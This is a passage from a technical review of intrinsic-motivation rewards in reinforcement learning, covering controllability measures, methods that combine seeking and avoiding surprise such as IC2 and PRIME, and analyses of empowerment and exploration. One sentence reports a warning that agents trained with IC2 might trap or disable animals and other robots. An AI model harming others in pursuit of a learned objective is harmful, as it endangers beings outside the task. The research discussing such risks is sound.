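Corcoll and colleagues then tested what simple classifiers could predict from each network's features. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

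| Change to detect | Controlled-effects network | Inverse-dynamics model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's position, box puzzle | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Boxes, box puzzle | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Distant lights switched by buttons | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Agent's position, Montezuma's Revenge | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The gap was widest for the agent's position in Clusters, the box puzzle. The controlled-effects network also tracked the agent better in the room with the lights (1.00 against 0.84) and in one with a moving spider (0.97 against 0.67), but it had little advantage for the lights themselves or in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Mohamed (2021) then tested whether better features lead to better exploration. Two agents received the episodic bonus of Never Give Up, one using controlled-effects features and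 the other inverse-dynamics features. In Clusters, the agent has to push coloured boxes against blocks of the same colour, and Mohamed made the reward rarer by giving it only when all the boxes of one colour were in place. The agent reached a top score of about 5 with controlled-effects features, against about 1 with inverse-dynamics features. The inverse-dynamics model identified the action about 90% of the time, so poor training does not explain the gap.

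Mohamed ran each agent with only three random seeds and designed the task to require exactly the information that inverse-dynamics features omit. In a simpler task with one key and one door, the two agents did equally well, both solving it in under a million steps, while an agent without a bonus took more than six million. In an empty room, the agent with inverse-dynamics features stayed near walls and corners, probably because several actions have the same result there. Its encoder has more difficulty telling them apart, which makes those places look more varied than they are.

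Separating the changes an agent causes from other changes helps only if something else is moving. In *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2020), Corcoll and Vicente trained an agent to pick up a ball in a room with demons. With one motionless demon, the agent learned faster when it considered every change. With two or three demons moving sideways or in circles, it learned only when it considered just the changes it caused.

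Controlled effects may not solve the remote-control problem. The next picture is unpredictable, so the network would predict an average of all the pictures. But to predict the change from the current picture to that average, it would still have to represent the current picture, so the agent could keep receiving a novelty bonus for new pictures.

### Influence over one object

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, accept the result that Corcoll and colleagues wanted to avoid. A robot arm next to a block has influence over it even while moving away, because they want to measure the situation and not the action. For object $j$ they define causal action influence as

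$$C^j(s) = I(s'_j\,;a \mid s),$$

with actions drawn uniformly at random. This is the influence of actions from the first section, applied to one object. It is also a lower bound on the agent's one-step empowerment over that object. In the example of the button and the screen, it is about 0.55 bits, while four levers that each bring up their own picture give 2 bits. The agent gets the 0.55 bits for being near the button, whether or not it presses it.

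A network predicts a bell curve for the object's next position after each of 64 random actions. The estimate of the measure is the average divergence of these curves from their mixture. In a simulation of an arm picking up a block, this estimate identified moments of influence with an average precision of 0.96. The simulator's contact sensor reached only 0.77, perhaps because the arm can influence the block just before touching it.

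With this measure as its only reward, the arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air. A held block moves whenever the arm moves, so holding it keeps influence high. When Seitzer and colleagues added the measure to a task reward as a bonus, the agent reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without it. Weighting the bonus too heavily made it dominate the task.

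The measure also has two uses that leave the reward unchanged. When the agent explored, it tried the action whose predicted effect on the block differed most from the average, which roughly halved the experience it needed. During training, it also replayed episodes more often if it had more influence in them. With all three uses combined, the agent succeeded 95% of the time after 3,000 episodes.

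### Changes that are still hard to make

An agent that learns skills without a task reward often learns only to move its own body, because that already produces distinguishable outcomes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, give it a reason to go on to harder things. Each skill is a direction $z$, and the agent earns

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s)) \cdot z.$$

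Here $\phi$ is a learned map of the states on which no step may be longer than a distance $d(s,s')$. Park and colleagues make $d$ large for changes that the current skills rarely produce:

$$d(s,s') = (s'-\mu(s))^{\top}\, \Sigma(s)^{-1}\, (s'-\mu(s)),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and the spread of the next state under those skills.

Suppose a gripper's steps have a standard deviation of 2 cm, while those of a block that hardly ever moves have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. If the expected movement is zero, a 2 cm movement counts as 1 for the gripper and 400 for the block. Once the agent pushes the block regularly and the block's standard deviation has grown to 1 cm, the same push counts as 4, and some other object becomes more rewarding.

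Apart from a constant and a term for the spread, this distance is proportional to surprisal, so the method is still a form of curiosity. The direction $z$ partly protects the method from noise, because a random change is as likely to go against the chosen direction as along it, so it earns no reward on average.

In a simulated kitchen, the agent learned to slide open a cabinet, then turned to the kettle and the microwave. It learned 10 of 13 tasks on average, where a task counted if at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. DIAYN learned 4, DADS learned none, and an earlier method that rewards plain distance learned 2. In three tasks with a robot arm, only Park and colleagues' agent learned to move the object without being told that the object mattered. It did about as well as the best earlier method did with that information.

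### What the methods need to know in advance

Seitzer and colleagues' method needs the full state of the environment, already divided into objects, and a designer to choose the object of interest. Blaes and colleagues' agent also receives observations divided into objects, but it learns which ones it can control. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues still chose by hand what their agent should control, rewarding control over only a ball or an inventory.

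Park and colleagues' method does not need the state to be divided into objects, but their agent received positions and joint angles as numbers, and they did not test it on images. The method may also miss skills that involve slow movement. Inverse-dynamics features and controlled-effects networks both work from images. However, controlled-effects networks need data in which the agent has tried many different actions in similar situations, ideally at random, and a trained agent tends to stop producing such data.

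Most of these methods also look only one step ahead. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that their features may miss an action whose effect takes longer to appear. If the agent pulls a lever and a door opens ten seconds later, none of the one-step measures would detect that the agent opened it. Blaes and colleagues' planner can link several tasks, but only if the agent notices each object moving.

An agent can also lose its influence while it explores. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (Loxley, 2025) studies small environments with traps that the agent can enter but not leave. The agent has a fixed number of steps to learn what its actions do. At each step it takes the action from which it currently learns the most, but until a set time it excludes any action that leads into a trap. In an example with two states and 20 steps, the agent spends six steps learning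 about the first state and enters the trap on the seventh, because it can learn about the trap too. The method finds the right time by simulating many runs of exploration in the same environment, so it does not suit an agent that has only one chance.

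## From 2021: combining the search for surprise with its avoidance

An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck at a noisy television, and one that avoids surprise can settle in a dark room. A designer who doesn't know how noisy the world will be can't safely choose either reward. Adding the two doesn't help if both measure surprise against the same record. A bonus of $-\log p(s)$ plus $w$ times SMiRL's reward of $\log p(s)$ equals $(w-1)\log p(s)$, which seeks surprise if $w$ is below 1, avoids it if $w$ is above 1, and is zero if $w$ is 1. Combining SMiRL with a count bonus avoided this problem because the two used different records. From 2021 on, several groups looked for other ways to combine the two aims.

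### Looking before settling

SMiRL assumes that the agent sees the whole state. An agent with only a camera can keep its view familiar by turning away from whatever moves. In 2021, *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues) proposed measuring the familiarity of the agent's beliefs about the world rather than of its view. If a goat wanders out of sight, for example, the agent becomes less certain where the goat is. To keep its beliefs steady, the agent has to find the goat and fence it in.

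A learned model turns the images and actions so far into a belief $q_t$, a probability distribution over hidden states. The average of all beliefs in the episode, $\bar q_t$, has low entropy only if the agent is certain at each moment and the world stays the same throughout. Rhinehart and colleagues tried several rewards based on $q_t$ and $\bar q_t$. As an example, the table gives the long-run reward per step, in bits, for a particle that jumps at random among four places at every step until the agent stops it.

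| Reward | Formula | Never look | Watch it | Stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log q_t]$ | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| State information gain | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\Vert\, \text{forecast})$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niche creation | $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log \bar q_t]$ | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2, the main method | $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\Vert\, \bar q_t)$ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | Sum of the two | −2 | 0 | 0 |

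Niche creation, which is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs, is the only reward here under which stopping the particle scores strictly highest. IC2 adds the entropy of the current belief to this reward, so IC2 penalizes changes in belief but not ignorance. In this example, an agent that never looks scores as well under IC2 as one that stops the particle. Rhinehart and colleagues included the entropy term to encourage exploration, and it helped a lot in their experiments.

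One test environment, TwoRoom, has an empty room next to a room with two moving particles that the agent can stop by tagging. IC2 agents kept 95% of the particles still on average, compared with 50% for niche creation, 25% for SMiRL and 61% for random actions. In a Doom scenario where a stationary player turns and shoots at approaching monsters, IC2 agents killed 28 on average, as many as an agent trained on the task reward and twice the 14 killed by an agent acting randomly. Agents trained on the sum of niche creation and information gain did nearly as well as IC2 agents in TwoRoom but killed no monsters. They watched the monsters instead, which fits the tie between watching and stopping in the last row of the table. Each result comes from three training runs.

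The method still uses curiosity. An agent has no reason to look for particles if its model does not represent them, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a second policy to go where an ensemble of models disagreed. They used the second policy's experience only to improve the model. They also warn that an agent trained with this method might trap or disable animals and other robots, because these are sources of uncertainty too.

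### Taking turns

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) gives each aim its own policy, and the two take turns controlling the same body. The Explore policy acts for a fixed number of steps, and then the Control policy takes over. Control receives SMiRL's reward only for what it observes during the second half of its turn, so it has some time to reach a predictable situation. Explore receives the negative of Control's total reward, so it gains nothing from noise that Control can quickly get away from and has to find situations from which recovery is hard.

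The argument for this game assumes that every observation $o$ can come from only one state $s$. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

$$H(o) = H(s) + \mathbb{E}_s\big[H(o \mid s)\big].$$

The first part is state entropy, and the second is the noise within each state. If an agent could choose freely how often to visit each state, it would maximize the sum by visiting each one in proportion to $2^{h}$, where $h$ is that state's noise in bits. With three quiet rooms and one whose flashing lights add 10 bits of noise, it would spend 99.7% of its time (1,024/1,027) in the room with the lights.

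Control tries to reach a quiet state in every turn. If it always succeeds, the noise term is the same whatever Explore does, and Explore can raise the entropy only by making Control end up in different quiet states. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the agent then gets close enough to every state to reach it within one turn. The proof requires a quiet state that Control can reach with certainty, in exactly one turn, from anywhere. An environment with a large noisy region would not meet this condition.

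In a grid world with four rooms, some of them with flashing lights, the two policies together visited every room during training. Random network distillation was slower and less thorough because the lights distracted it, and SMiRL stayed in the dark rooms. In a simpler world with one noisy and one dark room, Control first learned to go to the dark room. Explore then learned to run to the far end of the noisy room, so that Control could not get back in time. Control responded by shutting the door of the dark room during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get out.

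Without any task reward, the method beat four others in three of four Atari games. SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway, where the player has to avoid cars. However, the plots average the best three of six runs for each method, so they are a poor guide to what to expect from a single run.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the contest and trained a single network on both aims. Their method, MOSS, builds on an earlier one called CIC, which rewards transitions that differ from others in the agent's experience. MOSS reverses the sign halfway through each episode:

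$$r = \begin{cases} +\log(1+d) & \text{in the first half,} \\ -\log(1+d) & \text{in the second half.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance, measured on learned features, from a transition to its nearest neighbours among the other recorded transitions. The agent selects its skills with a code of 64 numbers, drawn from between 0 and 1 in the first half and between −1 and 0 in the second, so their sign indicates to the network which aim applies. Performance fell sharply when both aims shared the same codes.

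Zhao and colleagues trained simulated robots for 2 million steps without a task reward and then for 100,000 steps on each of 12 tasks. MOSS scored 6% higher than CIC overall. Most of the gain came from a four-legged robot, which scored 635 at walking with MOSS and 460 with CIC, while a two-legged robot did about equally well with both. Adversarial Surprise scored below CIC on ten of the tasks.

The result is odd because these simulations contain no randomness, so seeking surprise alone should have suited them. The skills trained to avoid surprise were not much use themselves, scoring 45 at running with the four-legged robot before any training on the task, while the surprise-seeking skills scored 370. CIC's skills, which came from seeking surprise all the time, scored only 248. Training on the opposite aim as well apparently improved the surprise-seeking skills, but Zhao and colleagues do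 not explain how.

When they randomly disturbed 30% of the two-legged robot's actions, CIC performed worse and MOSS's performance hardly changed. In two Doom scenarios, MOSS beat a version that only avoided surprise, but they report no Doom score for a version that only sought surprise.

On the two-legged robot, seeking surprise for 60% of each episode instead of half raised the running score from 531 to 599. A fixed schedule cannot adapt to what the agent encounters, so Zhao and colleagues also tried switching to the other aim whenever value estimates varied more than before across that aim's skills. This improved results on three of four tasks with the four-legged robot, but the threshold for switching needed tuning.

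### Choosing a direction by its effect

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent find out which direction suits its environment. (They had presented an earlier version at a workshop in 2023.) They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. Before each episode, their agent, S-Adapt, picks one of two rewards, SMiRL's or its negative. Afterwards it scores the choice by

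$$f = \left| \frac{H - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}} \right|,$$

where $H$ is the state entropy of the episode and $H_{\text{random}}$ is that of an agent acting at random. Suppose random actions give 20 bits, avoiding surprise brings this down to 12, and seeking surprise raises it to 24. The scores are 0.4 and 0.2, so the agent will mostly avoid surprise. A standard rule adds a bonus to whichever option it has tried less, so that it keeps checking both.

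This is close to Berseth and colleagues' test for unstable environments, but S-Adapt makes the comparison while it learns.

Hugessen and colleagues built two environments, one where avoiding surprise works and one where seeking it works. In Butterflies, the agent moves around a grid and catches butterflies that fly at random. Each catch removes a source of variety, so an agent that avoids surprise catches them, while one that seeks surprise leaves them alone. In Maze, only the agent moves, and it has to find a goal. An agent that avoids surprise stands still, while one that seeks surprise explores and reaches the goal. Both environments come in a small version of 10 by 10 cells and a large one of 32 by 32.

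S-Adapt chose to seek surprise in Maze and to avoid it in Tetris, and did well in both. In the large Butterflies grid it chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. In the small grid it wrongly chose to seek surprise and left the butterflies alone. Butterflies are so easy to catch there that even a random agent gets most of them, and avoiding them changes the entropy about as much as catching the rest. S-Adapt made the same mistake in the large grid when Hugessen and colleagues added enough butterflies.

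The score $f$ measures how much the agent can change, not whether the change is useful. In simplified versions of Atari games, S-Adapt matched an agent trained on the task reward in Freeway. It did not learn to play Seaquest or Space Invaders well, and in those games even an agent trained on the task reward had about the same entropy as a random one. S-Adapt also either seeks or avoids surprise for a whole episode, so it cannot explore a quiet corridor and then calm a noisy room at its end.

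### Separating what can be learned from what cannot

In July 2026 Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed to do without switching. Their method, PRIME, divides the surprise itself and treats the two parts differently.

Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works. The agent's forecast $p(s')$ is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Everything here is conditional on the current state, the action and the agent's past experience. For any $\theta$ and any next state $s'$,

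$$-\log p(s') = \log \frac{p(s' \mid \theta)}{p(s')} - \log p(s' \mid \theta),$$

because the two terms containing $p(s' \mid \theta)$ cancel. Now average both sides over the possible $\theta$ and over the next states that each would produce. The left side becomes the expected surprisal. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information between $s'$ and $\theta$, and the second becomes the average transition entropy:

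$$H(s') = I(s'; \theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(s' \mid \theta)\big].$$

This is the rule that the first section took from Elmoznino and colleagues. A surprisal bonus pays for both parts. PRIME aims to pay for the first and charge for the second:

$$U = I(s'; \theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(s' \mid \theta)\big].$$

The table shows this for four objects, in bits, with $\lambda = 0.5$ as in the experiments. The biased coin lands on one side nine times in ten, but the agent does not know at first which side.

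| Object | Learnable part at first | Irreducible part | $U$ at first | $U$ once known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Coin with two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Biased coin | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.23 |

All three coins have an expected surprisal of 1 bit on the first toss, but PRIME's target ranks them by how much the agent can learn from them. The agent tosses the biased coin while it can still learn from it and avoids it afterwards, so it moves from exploring to avoiding noise without a separate mechanism for switching between the two.

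The split helps only if $\theta$ represents lasting facts. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same equation to hidden states that keep changing, using a fair die as an example. Each throw reveals which face came up, so an agent rewarded for information about the state receives $\log_2 6$, about 2.6 bits, for every throw forever. This is also why the agents that Rhinehart and colleagues rewarded for state information gain kept watching monsters.

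Furutanpey and Dustdar say that the dark-room problem does not arise for PRIME because the reward favours low noise, not a small number of states. This is true while the agent still has things to learn. Afterwards, the blank wall ties for the highest score, or has the highest score alone if everything else in the environment is noisy. The objective then gives the agent no reason to leave it.

### From information gain to a visit count

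The reward that PRIME actually uses is

$$r = V_{\text{new}} - \lambda \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\big[V_{\text{noise}} - \alpha \tilde V_{\text{new}}\big]_+}{\sigma_0^2}\right).$$

$V_{\text{new}}$ stands in for the information gain and $V_{\text{noise}}$ for the transition entropy, which PRIME estimates from how much the features of the next state vary. $\tilde V_{\text{new}}$ adds up the novelty expected over the next four steps. The bracket with the plus sign becomes zero when its contents are negative, so the agent incurs no penalty for crossing a noisy place if there is enough to discover just beyond it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are both 0.5 in the experiments.

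PRIME keeps everything that defines the reward fixed for 1,000 steps at a time, which gives the value estimates a steady target. Furutanpey and Dustdar criticize S-Adapt and MOSS for changing the reward while the agent learns. The criticism is only partly fair, because the network in both methods receives the current aim, and PRIME's reward can still change abruptly every 1,000 steps.

They had planned to measure information gain by the disagreement among five networks that estimate future returns. But the five networks learned from shared targets and soon agreed with each other. By the end of training, their disagreement was about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in Butterflies and $9 \times 10^{-8}$ in Maze. In practice a visit count does the work:

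$$V_{\text{new}} = 0.405\, \tanh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier visits. This gives 0.23 on the first visit and 0.004 on the hundredth. Counts are a reasonable substitute, and Caron and colleagues cite work that interprets them as a measure of reducible uncertainty. However, Viteri and colleagues show that a count bonus can also reward variation that reveals nothing about the world. It depends on what the agent counts.

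PRIME counts combinations of the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, but ignores where the butterflies are. Furutanpey and Dustdar justify this by pointing out that the butterflies move at random, so there is nothing to learn from their positions. However, the agent did not have to discover this, because the designers already knew it. Including the number of butterflies has an even larger effect. With 100 cells and five actions, each catch opens up to 500 combinations that may still be new, so the count itself rewards catching butterflies. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that this is the main source of novelty in that environment.

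### Results in Butterflies and Maze

They used their own 10-by-10 versions of the two environments, one with six butterflies and the other with an S-shaped corridor. The settings were the same for both. The table gives averages over 15 runs, and "best" means the highest average over any 20 consecutive episodes during training. The disagreement method rewards transitions on which several forward models disagree.

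| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best in Butterflies | Best share of episodes reaching the goal in Maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 2.29 | – | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 2.99 | 1.00 |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 5.66 | 0.93 |

SMiRL failed in Maze, and the disagreement method did worse than random actions in Butterflies. PRIME worked in both environments, but so did random network distillation, an ordinary novelty bonus from 2018, which caught slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME but was more reliable in Maze. The two environments are therefore not a strong test of PRIME, which is meant to replace such bonuses.

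PRIME's success in Maze did not last, and in the final 20 episodes of training it reached the goal only 4% of the time. Performance with the other intrinsic rewards collapsed in the same way, while 14 of the 15 agents trained on the task reward still reached the goal every time. Furutanpey and Dustdar see this collapse as the predicted behaviour of an agent with nothing left to learn and no preferences. They suggest saving the agent as it was during its best period and training it further on the task, but a designer would need to measure task success to identify that period.

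The experiments say little about the noise penalty, the part of PRIME that sets it apart from a count bonus. Late in training, $V_{\text{noise}}$ was about 0.0023 in Butterflies. Even with no expected novelty to offset it, the penalty would then be

$$0.5 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{0.0023}{0.5}\right) \approx 0.0023,$$

while the count bonus was still about 0.006. Expected novelty also cancelled the penalty in 70% of training batches in Butterflies and 94% in Maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME with a single network in place of five and without the look-ahead term, and both changes made it slightly worse. They did not test it without the penalty.

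Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that these environments do not require the agent to avoid noise, because every catch removes some of it. An environment with permanent noise would be a better test, but they left that for later work, along with a direct comparison with S-Adapt and MOSS. Two months before their paper, *CIG* (2026), which proposes another reward for information gain, had used such an environment to compare six methods on three grid tasks with and without a noisy television. Larger environments would need a different measure of novelty, because an agent that sees camera images almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so a table of visits would stay nearly empty.

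## From 2025: whether seeking control makes an agent explore

PRIME and the methods before it reward an agent, at least in part, for learning. Empowerment rewards influence, and an agent can have a lot of influence without learning anything. Since 2025, researchers have examined how influence and learning are related, using proofs about ideal agents and experiments on people.

### Two flows of information

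When an agent exerts control, information passes from its actions to its observations. When it learns and acts on what it has learned, information passes the other way. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a group that includes Precup, call the capacity to be influenced by observations plasticity. They start from a known law, which splits the information shared by $n$ actions $A$ and $n$ observations $O$ into two flows:

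$$I(A_{1:n};O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n}) + I(O_{1:n}\hookrightarrow A_{1:n}).$$

The first term measures how much actions influence the observations that follow them, and the second measures how much observations influence later actions. If each observation is one of two pictures, the left side cannot exceed $n$ bits, so a larger value for one term leaves less room for the other. Suppose each of two levers reliably produces a different picture. Over 100 steps, an agent that pulls the levers at random sends 100 bits to the pictures and receives none from them. If the pictures are random instead, an agent that always presses the button matching the last picture receives 99 bits and sends none. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension.

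Plasticity differs from knowledge, though. The agent that copies random pictures shows plasticity but learns nothing by copying them, and an agent that learns a fact but never acts on it shows no plasticity. Testing for exploration therefore requires examining the evidence an agent collects.

### Reproducing what another agent would have seen

Viteri and colleagues proposed such a test in October 2026 and applied it to the machine from the first section, which has an alarm and a display. The agent makes a permanent choice between playing and inspecting the machine. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring but loses the display. The alarm rings at most once, after an unknown delay. While the display is on, the agent's button sets the digit and a coin toss sets the colour. Under either choice, moments when the display may change alternate with moments when the alarm may ring,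 and the agent always hears the alarm.

The test compares two policies by asking whether the history collected under one could stand in for the history the other would have collected. A decoder, which may use randomness, rewrites the first history as an imitation of the second. It knows both policies but not which of the possible worlds is the real one. Its error is

$$\delta = \min_{\text{decoder}}\; \max_{\text{world}}\; d(\text{imitation}, \text{real history}),$$

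where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. The first policy explores at least as well as the second if, for every length of target history, this error approaches zero as the first policy collects more experience.

A decoder can use the history of an agent that inspects to simulate the history of one that plays. It works out which buttons the playing agent would have pressed, fills in the digits, tosses coins for the colours and copies the record of the alarm. The reverse is impossible, because however long the alarm has been silent, the playing agent's history is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. If the decoder outputs "it will ring" with probability $p$, its error is $p$ if the alarm never rings and $1-p$ if it does, so one of these errors is at least 1/2. If an agent inspects with probability $s$, its history contains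 the answer with probability $s$, and otherwise the decoder has to guess. The error is therefore $(1-s)/2$, and no later action reduces it.

### Why the empowered agent plays

Empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observation, is easy to calculate here. Suppose the display is on and the agent picks each digit half the time. The reading then has 2 bits of entropy, of which 1 bit, the colour, remains once the buttons are known. Empowerment is thus 1 bit whenever the observation comes from the display. It is zero when the observation comes from the alarm, because no button affects the alarm, and after an inspection it is always zero. Half of all observations come from the display, so the average reward is

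$$(1-s)\cdot\frac{1+0}{2} + s\cdot 0 = \frac{1-s}{2} \text{ bits per step.}$$

Only policies that never inspect reach the maximum of half a bit. The reward happens to equal the decoder's error, so every gain in empowerment comes with an equal loss of evidence. This result holds for action sequences of any length, so looking further ahead does not help. Giving more weight to future rewards does not help either. With a discount of 0.99 and one-step empowerment, playing is worth about 50 bits more than inspecting.

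The proof covers action sequences fixed in advance and judged by the last observation alone. Letting the agent react along the way, or counting every observation, should not give it a reason to inspect, since no button affects what the agent sees afterwards.

Viteri and colleagues' test is strict because it measures an agent's error in the worst of infinitely many possible worlds. Their prior gives a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, a playing agent can put the chance of a later alarm at about 0.1%. It has learned nearly everything if we measure average uncertainty, but its worst-case error is still 1/2. The case against empowerment does not depend on the worst-case standard, however. If the machine had no alarm and held one secret bit that only an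 inspection could reveal, an empowered agent would still play and would never learn the bit.

### Which rewards pass the test

Viteri and colleagues applied the test to other intrinsic rewards, some in separate small examples. The table gives the error that remains for policies that maximize each reward, however much more experience they collect. An error of zero means the policy explores as well as any other.

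| Reward | Example | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment, average or discounted | Alarm | 1/2 |
| Count bonus, over 64 steps or more | Alarm | 1/2 |
| Surprisal, discounted | Alarm | 1/2 |
| State entropy, discounted | Three states | 1/2 |
| DIAYN | Five states | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Absolute change in beliefs, discounted | Alarm | 0 |
| Absolute change in beliefs, discount 0.9 or higher | Four bits | 1/2 |
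| Information gain, discounted | Alarm, four bits | 0 |
| Information gain, undiscounted total | Alarm | 0 to 1/2 |
| Information gain, undiscounted total | Four bits | 0 |

The count bonus fails because the display keeps producing different readings, while an agent that inspects sees almost only a dark screen. State entropy fails in an example with two possible worlds. One action always leads to one state in the first world and the other state in the second, so it reveals which world the agent is in. The other action leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds, so it spreads the agent's visits more widely without revealing anything.

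The four-bit example shows how two similar rewards for learning can favor different actions. One action reveals all four bits of a secret at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. An agent rewarded for information gain prefers the first action because it reveals more bits. If the reward is instead the sum of absolute changes in the agent's beliefs, the agent prefers the second, because this reward favors frequent changes in belief. Each single bit changes its beliefs by a total of 1, so revealing three in a row gives a reward of up to 3, while revealing all four at once gives only 1.875.

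If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each of them nonzero probability, any policy that explores strictly better also earns strictly more undiscounted information gain. The same holds for the Brier reward, which adds up squared changes in beliefs. This guarantee doesn't cover the alarm, which has infinitely many possible delays. Every policy there gains 2 bits in the long run, so inspection and play have the same undiscounted total. Discounting favors inspection because the agent learns sooner that way.

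Viteri and colleagues also define a score that rewards every strict improvement in any set of worlds, but they prove that no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy. Its practical advantage is uncertain. They calculated three-step policies for 22 small sets of worlds. When judged on imitating four-step histories, the policies that minimized average imitation error did better than the Brier reward on 18 sets. In an earlier comparison on ten sets, a related objective never performed best.

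Viteri and colleagues trained no agents. All these results concern policies that maximize a reward exactly, in worlds they built to expose a difference. During training, a real agent would start the machine many times and sometimes inspect it by chance, so its training data could contain evidence that its final policy no longer gathers. It also matters that the choice is permanent. If the agent could inspect and then switch the display back on, it would lose influence only briefly, but empowerment would still give it no reason to inspect.

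### Controllable but pointless objects

The display is one example of a problem that Anatoly Belikov calls "camping on a toy" in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. He argues that an empowered agent can become obsessed with any object that has many settings and responds reliably, and he compares such an agent to a person addicted to a video game.

The trap follows from what empowerment measures. For successive states $s$ and $s'$,

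$$H(s') = H(s' \mid s) + I(s;s').$$

State entropy, on the left, is high if the agent visits many different states. In a world without noise, the first term on the right is the influence of the agent's actions, which is high if many different states can follow each state. A keypad with 16 keys, each of which brings up its own symbol, gives the agent 4 bits of influence per press, however often it presses. In a ring of 1,000 rooms with two doors each, a full tour would give a state entropy of about 10 bits, but the agent has only 1 bit of influence per step, so an agent that maximizes empowerment stays at the keypad.

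Agents can also become toys for each other. If one agent answers every message predictably, the other fully controls the replies, and the two can exchange arbitrary messages forever.

Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve this, and he proposes to change the environment instead. People stop playing because they get hungry. His agents would likewise use up energy $e$ with every action and would have to find food, and when they ran low their actions would become weaker and less precise:

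$$a_{\text{effective}} = m(e)\,a + \sigma(e)\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise. As the energy level falls, $m$ falls and $\sigma$ rises. Suppose $m$ equals the remaining share of energy and $\sigma$ is minus its natural logarithm, as he suggests. For actions with an average squared size of 1 and no other noise, the capacity formula for Gaussian channels gives 1.90 bits at 80% energy and 0.30 bits at 50%. An agent that seeks future empowerment would therefore learn to eat without a reward for eating.

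This should interrupt the camping, but it gives the agent no reason to do anything new. Belikov expects a cycle of foraging, playing and returning to base. If the food is next to the keypad, the agent would hardly have to leave. Food that moves or escapes would demand more of the agent, and he suggests comparing stationary food with prey that tries to get away. Other agents might also disturb a toy, unless each settles down with its own. Belikov has proposed the environment, with time spent on toys as one of the measurements, but has reported no results from it.

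### People in an open-ended game

People also play with things that respond to them, and they explore far better than current reinforcement-learning agents. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) examined which information measures correlate with good exploration. They had 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play a simplified version of Crafter, the survival game from the section on learned empowerment, for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a video about the controls but received no goal or score. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on one of three rewards: a novelty bonus, state entropy, or a reward for surviving and unlocking achievements. They did 13 runs with each reward, each lasting a million steps.

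The adults scored higher than both intrinsically motivated agents on every measure of exploration, and the agents needed over 100 times as much play to reach similar performance. Among the human players, higher state entropy and higher empowerment were both associated with more achievements (at the 5% significance level), but information gain was not. Over time, state entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent should seek variety at first and control later.

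They calculated a player's empowerment by adding up the one-step empowerment of all states. They estimated how reliably each action worked from the player's own record and treated untried actions as if their results were random. A player's total therefore rises when the player discovers what an action does, even if the world offers no more control than before. It also rises with progress in the game, because a state includes the inventory and each new tool adds states in which more actions work. The achievements also mark the changes a player can bring about, so some correlation was likely whatever the players were trying to do.

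Information gain was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was an average per step, while empowerment was a running total. Chopping down the same kind of tree fifty times to build something lowers a player's average. Another reason, according to Lidayan and colleagues, is that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons do nothing.

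The strongest correlation they report involves children's speech rather than either measure. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who more often named a goal, such as getting some meat, unlocked more achievements per game ($\rho = 0.8$). With so few children, this is only weak evidence.

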